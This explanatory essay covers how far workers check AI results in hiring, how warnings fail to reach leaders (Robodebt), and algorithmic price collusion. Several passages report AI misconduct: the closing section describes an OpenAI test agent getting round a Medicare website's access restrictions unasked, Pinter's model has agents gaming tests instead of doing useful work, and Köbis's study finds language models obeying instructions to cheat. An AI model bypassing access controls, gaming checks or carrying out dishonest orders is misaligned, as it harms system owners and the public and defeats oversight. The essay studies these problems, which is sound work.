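| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.60 | 0.860 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.53 | 0.924 |

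When the system decides, raising its capability $E$ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the employer's payoff from 0.776 to 0.724. The system's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but the worker's falls from 0.576 to 0.324 because she makes less effort and the employer needs her less often. The payoff is lowest at $E = 0.44$, and the employer does better than with no system only if $E$ is above 0.89.

With these values, the employer should leave the decision to the worker unless $E$ is above 0.875. Athey and colleagues state a simplified condition that, for this cost function, would give the decision to the system at any $E$ below $\alpha$. This condition doesn't follow from their equations, as the row for 0.2 shows. The error is in the ratio of the two effort levels, which should be $(1-\beta E)/(1-E)$ here. The error doesn't affect their main result, that a better system lowers the worker's effort.

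How much the employer loses depends heavily on the assumptions. With quadratic costs, a worker without a system works hard enough never to fail, so any system is compared with a perfect record. (Athey and colleagues' general model rules this out by making certainty infinitely costly.) The employer's payoff also leaves out the effort the worker saves. If the two sides' interests are further apart, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or below, a better system always helps the employer when the system has the final say, because the lost effort was worth less to begin with.

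The timing of the recruiter's effort also matters. If she could wait to see which applications the system failed to score, she would work hard on those, and there would be little problem. In the basic model, the system either finds the employer's favourite or reports nothing, so it never gives a wrong answer. But a real scoring system gives a score whether or not it has found the favourite, so the recruiter doesn't know where her effort is needed.

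Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may want a less reliable system than it could have, or even a biased one whose choices the worker dislikes, to keep the worker trying. This follows partly because the employer in their model can choose only the system and who decides, not the worker's pay. In recruitment, it would also mean giving some applicants worse scores to keep recruiters attentive.

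### What recruiters did with better and worse systems

In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua tested a similar idea on professional recruiters. The paper has apparently not appeared in a journal. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues still cite it as a working paper in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an article published online in June 2026.

The paper begins with a model in which a recruiter sees an applicant's score and can either decide based on it or find out for certain, at a cost $C$, whether the applicant is good. She checks only if the score leaves her unsure enough, with the probability that the applicant is good between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise system produces more scores near the extremes, so she checks fewer applicants, even though some of the scores she accepts are wrong.

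The accuracy of the final decisions therefore falls and then rises as the system improves. Suppose half of the applicants are good and a check costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to the recruiter. With a system that would be right 65% of the time on its own, she checks about 90% of applicants, and 98.6% of final decisions are correct. With a system that would be right 82% of the time, she checks 39%, and 95.7% of final decisions are correct. With one that would be right 97% of the time, she checks 6%, and 98.8% are correct.

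As the system improves, the average value of a decision to the reviewer, minus the effort she spends checking, rises from 0.81 to 0.88 and then to 0.98, where 1 is a correct decision that took no effort. So the dip in accuracy is a loss only to people who care more about accuracy than she does, such as her employer or the applicants.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to judge that ability alone, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for every applicant. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

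Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a system or with one of three: a weaker system that was right about 75% of the time, a stronger one that was right about 85% of the time, and a benchmark that gave the true answer. The instructions gave the system's accuracy. Recruiters did the first four résumés alone and the next eight with their system, learning each time whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 résumés, on which recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures for each of the three systems are the average for the group without a system plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effect.

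| System | Accuracy of system alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the stronger system spent much less time on each résumé than those with the weaker one, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The paper is famous for its accuracy result, which is much less secure. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.5$). A second measure, on a ten-point scale, counted confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. The group with the weaker system scored about 0.2 points better on it, which is borderline evidence ($p$ between 0.05 and 0.06).

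Retellings have overstated the result. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, though this difference too could be chance. Yet Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

It's also doubtful that recruiters with the stronger system reduced their effort, since they took about as long as recruiters with no system. Recruiters with the weaker system took 50% longer. Neither Athey and colleagues' model nor Dell'Acqua's own predicts this, since in both a person makes the most effort when she has no useful system. Perhaps these recruiters needed time to reconcile their own opinions with advice they didn't trust. They did not open significantly more sections of the résumés, so they seem to have spent the extra time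 thinking about much the same information.

The share of recommendations that recruiters followed is also odd. If two people are right 72% and 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 61% of yes-or-no decisions without consulting each other. Recruiters followed the weaker system only 53% of the time. Either they deliberately disagreed with it, or the measure counts something narrower than agreement.

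If the recruiters with the stronger system had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. Even those with the perfect system, who knew that it was almost always correct, overruled it often enough to get 15% of decisions wrong. Dell'Acqua uses the random assignment to the stronger or weaker system to estimate that following the advice more often reduced accuracy. But this assignment changed both the quality of the advice and how often people followed it, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of following it.

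Experienced recruiters gained about three points of accuracy from the weaker system, while the others gained almost nothing. With the perfect system, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others (11 points against 17). Dell'Acqua attributes both results to the experienced recruiters' greater readiness to think for themselves, which helps only if the system makes mistakes they can recognise.

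The experiment gives good evidence that recruiters spend less time on each case when they know a system is better. It doesn't show that the company should buy the worse system. Dell'Acqua gave every recruiter the same kind of bonus, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people check when errors cost them more money.

### When the reviewer gains and the company loses

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) explicitly models the conflict between reviewer and employer. A worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system and accept the result, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task herself if she finds an error. She chooses what is best for her, and Huang and colleagues then work out what her choice is worth to her employer.

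In the default example, the worker does the task correctly 75% of the time and the system 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so she has 14 at stake. The institution gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so it has 26 at stake. It also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, for example by having to pay more for heavier workloads. These numbers are only illustrative, and the payoffs are in arbitrary units.

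The worker's efficiency, $\beta$, determines how much effort the task takes. (It has nothing to do with Athey and colleagues' $\beta$.) Doing the task herself costs her $5(1-\beta)$, which is 2.5 for a worker with $\beta = 0.5$. If she hands it to the system and doesn't check, she saves the 2.5. Her chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, which costs her 10% of 14, or 1.4. So she gains

$$2.5 - 0.10 \times 14 = 1.1$$

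The institution benefits from only 30% of the effort she saves but loses 10% of its larger stake:

$$0.3 \times 2.5 - 0.10 \times 26 = -1.85$$

She hasn't misjudged anything. She knows that the system is less accurate than she is, and she still does better by accepting its results.

Whether she checks depends mostly on how good she is at it. Huang and colleagues measure this with $\alpha$ (again unrelated to the earlier $\alpha$). A worker who puts effort $s$ into checking, at a cost of $s$, detects an error with probability

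$$\phi(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+2\alpha s}$$

With an effort of 0.68, a worker with $\alpha = 1$ detects 58% of errors, while one with $\alpha = 0.1$ detects only 12%.

The system makes an error 35% of the time. If the worker detects one, she has a 75% chance of correcting it, which is worth $0.75 \times 14 = 10.5$ to her. Redoing the task costs her 2.5, so detecting an error is worth 8. The first small amount of checking detects errors at a rate of $2\alpha$ per unit of effort, so each unit brings her $0.35 \times 8 \times 2\alpha = 5.6\alpha$ and costs her 1. This checking is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.18.

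A worker with $\alpha = 1$ does best with an effort of 0.68. The table compares her with a worker who does the task without the system and one who accepts all of its output.

| What the worker does | Correct results | Value to worker | Value to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Accepts the system's result unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checks the system's result ($\alpha = 1$) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

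With a good checker, the institution gains about 1.7 compared with having no system, and the worker gains too. Even she checks less than the maximum effort of 1, which would be best for the institution. A worker whose $\alpha$ is between about 0.18 and 0.37 checks a little, but too little to make up for the system's errors, so the institution still loses. In the hiring example, a manager could see recruiters checking results and still be worse off than before the company bought the system.

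Better technology can also make the institution worse off. Take an efficient worker with $\beta = 0.8$ who cannot detect errors at all. Doing the task costs her only 1, so with a system that is right 65% of the time she prefers to work alone. If the vendor improves the system to 70%, she switches to accepting everything, which raises her payoff by 0.3 and lowers the institution's by 1. She picks the option with the larger total payoff, so a small improvement in the system can move her from doing every case herself to doing none.

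The same worker's deference would be biased if she believed the system was right 70% of the time when it was still right only 65% of the time. She would accept everything, expecting to gain 0.3, but would lose 0.4, and the institution would lose 2.3. Correcting her belief would make her go back to doing the work herself. It would not change the behavior of the worker in the first example, whose beliefs were already correct. Huang and colleagues extend the model to mistaken beliefs and find that overestimating the system widens the range of workers whose deference harms the institution.

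Little data supports the model so far. To show how an employer might estimate the numbers, Huang and colleagues use the records of one clinician who read 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI but fully matched the experts on 15 cases, compared with 17 without it. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a test of the theory.

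### When companies decide how much to check

So far, this section has considered companies that want more checking than their reviewers provide. But a company may also have its own reasons to check too little, and economists disagree about whether it will.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking, not the cost of doing the work, will increasingly limit how much useful work AI can do. In their model, a company automates a task if the system does it for less than a person's wage. A person can afford to verify the result only if the cost of verifying is below a budget $B$, which represents what the check is worth. They write the cost of verifying as

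$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the wage of the person who checks, $t$ is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known, and $S$ is that person's experience. Experience helps because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. But experts are also expensive. If someone with twice the experience earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

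Hiring scores are cheap to produce and, by this formula, very expensive to verify. The company may need months to learn whether a new employee is good at the job, and it never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Catalini and colleagues call this combination of cheap automation and unaffordable verification the "Runaway Risk Zone". They argue that companies will use unverified systems anyway, because each company keeps the savings while much of the risk falls on other people.

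The model measures the overall problem as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. This measure can hide unverified AI use, because tasks that people can verify but AI can't yet do cancel out tasks that AI can do but people can't verify. If each kind made up 30% of the economy, the gap would be zero, even though companies might be using unverified systems for nearly a third of all tasks. The model also assumes that unverified work produces nothing of value. That is too strong for a scoring system that is right 95% of the time, since its results are mostly useful whether or not anyone checks them.

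Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, starts from different assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion, that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. His model has no human reviewer. A firm's owner gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to earning a good score in ways that don't help the firm, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The owner can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the diversion less rewarding to the agent.

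If one owner buys more checks, the agent does more useful work and the firm's profit rises. But when every owner does this, all the firms produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents have less reason to do it, which partly offsets the effect of the checks. Each owner ignores how their own checks affect the other firms in this way. So in Pinter's model, everyone would be slightly better off if all the owners agreed to check a little less, provided diversion carries no wider risk.

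If diversion can contribute to a disaster that hits every firm, more verification also protects other firms. This benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect. Pinter finds a clearer gain from moving a little money from AI capacity to verification. The better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and risk fall.

Pinter's model differs from Huang and colleagues' mainly in who decides how much to check. Pinter's owner pays for the checks and keeps the resulting profit, whereas Huang's worker has to do the checking herself and has barely half as much at stake as the institution. Pinter's model differs from Catalini and colleagues' in who suffers from errors. Catalini's companies pass much of the damage to outsiders, and Pinter's result that owners may verify too much is certain to hold only when outsiders bear none of it.

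At a company that scores job applications, the recruiters have less at stake than the company does, and the company has less at stake than a rejected applicant, whose loss doesn't appear in its accounts. So even if the recruiters checked as much as the company wanted, they might still check too little from the applicants' point of view. The wage effect gives the company no reason to check less, because that effect arises only when many firms change their checking together.

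### When deferring is correct

Accepting the system's results is sometimes best for both the worker and the institution. In Huang and colleagues' example, suppose the worker with $\beta = 0.5$ is too poor a checker for checking to be worthwhile. She gains from accepting everything once the system is right more than 57% of the time, because she saves so much effort. The institution gains only once the system is right more than about 72% of the time. Between those figures, her deference is rational but harms the institution. Above 72%, both gain, even though she would still be slightly more accurate than the system until it is right 75% of the time.

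Checking can also do harm when the reviewer overrules correct results. Suppose a system is right about 950 of 1,000 applications. A recruiter who checks them all detects 60% of the errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct results, so she fixes 30 errors and creates about 48 new ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, she should leave the results alone. With this system and this detection rate, checking improves the results only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about 3% of the correct ones.

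However, mistakes are often not equally serious. If the company interviews an unsuitable applicant, it loses an hour or two, whereas a suitable applicant who is rejected may miss out on a job. A recruiter could reasonably approve nearly all the interviews the system recommends and still check the applications it rejects.

Even accurate checking may cost more than it saves. If a recruiter costs the company $40 an hour and spends six minutes on each application, reading all 10,000 costs $40,000 a month. With 500 wrong results and a detection rate of 60%, the company pays about $133 for each error it catches. That seems cheap compared with the company's loss of a good employee or the applicant's loss of a job. If the system made only 50 errors a month, each catch would cost about $1,333, and the company could reasonably ask whether to spend the money elsewhere. A company that counts only its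 own losses will stop checking sooner than one that also counts applicants' losses.

These calculations assume that people know how accurate the system is. Athey and colleagues make the system's capability common knowledge, Dell'Acqua told recruiters the figure, and the workers in Huang and colleagues' main model also know it. A real company may have only the vendor's figure, and accuracy can change when different people start to apply. Checking is then also a way to find out whether the system can still be trusted. The manager and every recruiter who uses the system would benefit from that knowledge, but the recruiter who checks spends her own time on it, so she has too little reason to check, even when the system is almost always right.

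## How legal exposure drops out of what leaders see

A recruiter who reads an application carefully learns about one applicant, but whether the company is breaking the law often depends on what happens to thousands. The board knows about those thousands only through other people's summaries. Directors can miss a breach because it is hidden in an average, because someone below them holds back a warning, because the system has come to operate in a way nobody chose, or because it suits them not to ask.

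### What an accuracy of 97% can hide

Suppose the scoring system wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants in a month, or 3% of the 10,000 applicants. One ethnic group accounts for 1,000 of the applicants but 120 of the wrong rejections. For simplicity, suppose everyone the system recommends is qualified, so it makes no other mistakes.

| | The ethnic group | Everyone else | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
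| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Recommended by the system | 450 (45%) | 5,400 (60%) | 5,850 (58.5%) |
| Rejected by the system | 550 | 3,600 | 4,150 |
| Qualified but rejected | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Wrong rejections as a share of applicants | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong rejections as a share of rejections | 22% | 5% | 7% |

The board sees none of this. Its quarterly report has two figures for the system: 97% of results were correct, and recruiters overruled 1%. The first figure comes from the vendor, which tested the system on past applications that experts had graded, and it happens to hold for this company too. It is an average of 88% for the ethnic group and 98% for everyone else, weighted by the number of applicants:

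$$0.1 \times 88\% + 0.9 \times 98\% = 97\%$$

Because the group makes up only a tenth of the applicants, a rise in its error rate barely changes the average. Suppose the vendor releases an update that lowers the error rate for the majority from 2% to 1% but raises it for the group from 12% to 20%. Wrong rejections fall from 300 to 290, so the next report shows a slight improvement.

A director who compared the two figures would see that recruiters missed most of the wrong rejections, even though the override rate alone looks like confirmation that the system works well. Recruiters overruled 100 results, so even if every override rescued a qualified applicant, at least 200 wrong rejections remained. The detection rate is therefore at most a third, and it could be zero.

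Individual recruiters are no better placed to see the pattern. A recruiter who handles 500 applications a month would get about 50 from the group, and the system would wrongly reject six of those applicants and nine of the others. Even if she caught all 15 mistakes, most would be among the majority. She also may not know which applicants belong to the group. The head of recruitment could compare the groups, but only if the company asks applicants about their ethnicity and enough of them answer. Some companies prefer not to hold such data, which makes the difference between the groups much harder to find without reducing it.

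Anyone with the data can do a first check with one division, without understanding the model or knowing which of its results are wrong. In the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If a hiring procedure selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the highest group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The company's system recommends 45% of one group and 60% of the others, so the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

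The rule is crude, though, and the ratio alone can't prove whether a company has broken the law. With 20 applicants in each group, a procedure that selected nine from one and 12 from the other would also have a ratio of 0.75, but a difference of three people could easily be chance, which the guidelines themselves allow for. (With 1,000 and 9,000 applicants, chance is not a realistic explanation.) The rule also compares pass rates, so it can miss large differences in rejection rates. If a system passed 94% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio would be 0.95, well above the threshold, even though the first group's rejection rate was six times as high.

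The ratio's most serious limit is that it doesn't account for who was qualified. In the example, 57% of the group and 62% of the others are qualified, so an error-free system would have produced a ratio of 0.92. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from mistakes. But an error-free system would also produce 0.75 if 45% of one group and 60% of the other were qualified. To tell these situations apart, someone has to find out which rejections were wrong, for example by having experts review a sample.

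### Warnings that stopped on the way up

Nobody at this company knows about the 120 people. In Australia, government lawyers described the Robodebt scheme's central legal problem in writing before it began, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

Robodebt was a system for finding people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally gave earnings for a longer period, often a whole year. The system spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, for example with old payslips, the government claimed money back.

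Suppose someone earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. She made A$20,800 over the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Judged by that average, she would wrongly appear to have concealed A$800 of income in every fortnight she received benefits.

This calculation was easy to explain and simple enough for anyone to check by hand, and it was plainly unreliable for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants. The opacity was organisational, because what the lawyers had written either did not reach the people who approved the scheme or reached them in a form that no longer led them to stop it.

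The table shows who had which information, according to the 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony. The two departments involved were Human Services, which ran the scheme, and Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

| Date | Who had the information | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Social Services | Advice from its own lawyers that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation |
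| February 2015 | The minister for social services, Scott Morrison | A briefing from Human Services which mentioned advice that the law would have to change |
| Early 2015 | Cabinet | A proposal stating that no change in the law was needed |
| From March 2017 | Human Services | Rulings by a member of the appeals tribunal that averaging alone could not prove a debt |
| August 2018 | Social Services | Draft advice from an outside law firm that the practice was unlawful |
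| September 2019 | The government | An opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, that the practice had no lawful basis |

Within a few months of the first legal advice, doubt about whether the scheme was lawful had become an assurance that it was. Officials had removed the mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal, but the scheme still used it. Later warnings didn't reach senior leaders. Human Services neither appealed against the tribunal rulings, which would have led to a more public hearing, nor applied them to other people's debts. Social Services never asked the law firm to finalise its draft. By the time the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

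It is harder to establish what the leaders knew. When the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, he observed that saying ministers and senior officials should have known the scheme was unlawful was very different from proving that they did know. The Royal Commission had much better evidence two years later but still reached different conclusions about different people.

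Morrison, who later became prime minister, received a written briefing that the law would need to change, but the Cabinet proposal stated the opposite. The Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why. It did not find that he secretly believed the scheme was illegal. Morrison rejected the finding and maintained that he had relied on his officials' advice. The Commission went further with the most senior official at Human Services, concluding that she knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet, though she had called it an oversight. It inferred her knowledge from the weight of the evidence, including the fact that the promised savings depended on averaging.

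A warning can also disappear without anyone intending to suppress it. Suppose a recruiter notices that the system keeps rejecting good applicants with foreign degrees. Her concern has to pass to a team leader, then the head of recruitment, then an executive and then the board. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, the board hears about it only 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). Even then, the board may hear only that recruiters have "some concerns about quality", which doesn't sound like a legal issue.

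### Unlawful results that nobody chose

People designed the unlawful method in Robodebt, but a system that learns from data can find one by itself. There may then be no memo and no one who knows enough to object. Economists have studied this most closely in algorithms that set prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which competing firms let algorithms choose their prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each one kept a table with an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much profit it could expect in the long run if it charged the price $a$ after seeing that the previous period's prices were $s$. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

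$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the algorithm has just made, $s'$ is the new set of prices, $\delta$ is the weight it gives to future profit, and $\eta$ determines how far one new experience changes the estimate. At first the algorithms often picked prices at random, but over time they increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

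Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by comparing the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profit under normal competition, $\pi^N$, and the profit they would make if they acted as a single monopoly, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

$\Delta$ is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel, and with two firms it was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. Each algorithm had learned that undercutting the other was unprofitable, and human cartels use the same threat of retaliation to stop members from cutting prices.

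It's unclear how much of this applies to real markets. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, in a market that hardly changed, against rivals using the same method. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that the outcome depends heavily on how the algorithm learns. In its simulations, prices were much more competitive when the algorithm also worked out what it would have earned at other prices.

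Evidence from real markets is suggestive but indirect. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

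Newer systems don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The instructions told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, so a manager who read them would probably have approved them. Within a few hundred periods, the agents were setting prices well above the competitive level, and innocuous-looking changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high those prices were.

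High prices alone don't show that a firm has broken the law, because competition law is mostly concerned with agreements between firms, and these algorithms set prices without one. But the directors of such a firm would not know there was a legal question. Their reports would show that margins had improved since the firm bought the software.

The best-known lawsuits over pricing software are the RealPage cases. RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought a series of class actions against it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). They alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude. By their account, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which it used to recommend rents to all of them.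 Their claim did not involve an algorithm that taught itself to punish price cuts.

The US Justice Department sued on similar grounds in 2024. It alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to let the software accept recommendations automatically, and that staff had to justify charging a different rent. If this is true, property managers faced the same imbalance of effort as the participants in the annotation experiment.

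Most of the main disputes have since ended in settlements. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's agreement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using confidential, non-public information to help landlords set rents, but it doesn't have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). North Carolina's own case was still active at that point.

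In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to the renters' settlements. They are worth $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official claims website. Before the approval, the site stated that the settling defendants denied all the allegations and that the court had not decided who was right.

The settlements show that a company can't count on a vendor to absorb a product's legal risk, because the landlords were defendants too. Greystar, one of the country's largest, separately agreed to pay $7 million to settle with several states, WSOC-TV reports. The District of Columbia, which brought its own case, has settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

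The settlements contain no findings of fact, so they don't establish what any landlord's directors knew. The plaintiffs alleged that landlords took part in a conspiracy, which would mean that somebody chose to take part. It's plausible that some directors instead saw rising revenue and never asked which data produced the recommended rents, but this is a guess.

In recruitment, the course of action that no one chose is more likely to be discrimination. A company might ask its system to find applicants who resemble its longest-serving staff. If those staff had fewer career breaks, the system could learn to score applicants with breaks lower and so reject more women, even though no one wrote or approved such a rule.

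### When it is convenient not to know

Leaders who benefit from a result may also prefer not to know how the system achieved it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They reasoned that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that cheating should threaten this self-image less if they can get a machine to do it without telling it to.

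In the first study, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program, in one of three ways, to report for them. A second study, with 801 people, let those in the program groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same as in the first study.

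| How the participant reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers. To lie, those participants had to give the program an explicit rule, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one, so they could not claim ignorance of what it would do. Simply having a program between themselves and the report seems to have made some people less honest. Vaguer instructions lowered honesty much further.

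To get the 15% figure, Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose the setting at the accuracy end of a seven-setting dial. Someone who chose at random would have had a one-in-seven chance, or 14%, of counting as honest. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls themselves and when they changed the labels on the dial, so vaguer instructions do seem to have led to more cheating. But the figure doesn't mean that the other 85% deliberately decided to cheat. Some may have thought a middle setting was a reasonable compromise, and such a dial is convenient because it lets people think so.

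About half of the participants in the second study delegated whether or not their method allowed vague instructions, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to delegate when it did. This result also counts against the idea that people delegate *in order* not to know. Participants took advantage of vagueness when it was available, but there's no sign that they sought it out.

Two further studies compared instructing a machine with instructing a person. In the first, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die game in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to 975 other people and to large language models. Participants were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. In the second, people reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, those instructing a machine asked it to declare slightly less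 of the income (82.9%) than those instructing a person did (85.0%).

The models were much more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat as much as possible. They followed about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax task, while people followed only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four, so today's rates may be quite different.

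An employee who refuses an order may also complain to a colleague, ask for the instruction in writing or go to the legal department, and any of these can bring the problem to someone who would stop it. If a company replaced her with a program that carried out the order, its leaders would lose one way of finding out about the problem.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. Explicitly forbidding the model to misreport die rolls, at the end of the instructions, worked best. But a company can write such a specific prohibition only if someone has thought about which rule the system might break, so leaders who would rather not think about it are unlikely to supply one.

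None of the participants was a manager acting for a company, and the most any of them could gain by cheating in the die game was 25 cents, so applying the findings to executives requires inference. An executive who tells the head of recruitment to cut the cost per hire by a third, and leaves the method to her and the vendor, has done something similar to turning the dial. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the executive suspects what will follow. The Robodebt case raises the same difficulty. It is documented that Social Services left the legal advice in draft, but that alone doesn't show whether officials were avoiding an answer or had other reasons.

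### How long the news can take

Even when an organisation finds and reports a problem, the news can arrive months late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had given the agent a question about medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the website blocked some of the information the agent was looking for, and that the agent then found a way around the restrictions, which nobody had asked it to do.

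Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The breach occurred on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and spent several days confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

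The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who was particularly critical of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Prompt reporting would have removed less than half of the delay, because up to 54 days had passed before OpenAI identified the breach. Services Australia hadn't noticed it either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

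Kwon told the inquiry that the notice was late partly because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also thought staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and therefore wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia seems to have treated it similarly. Its head of cybersecurity first told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". This was accurate, but an executive who reads that phrase thinks of a flaw that needs fixing, and may not realise that someone has already used it or that this may have been a crime.

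The documents are fairly precise about when the prime minister's office found out, but less so about when OpenAI's leaders did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but this may mean only that a security team recorded it then, not that Sam Altman, the chief executive, or anyone else in senior management had heard about it. Kwon's remark about what staff were thinking is an executive's interpretation after the event.

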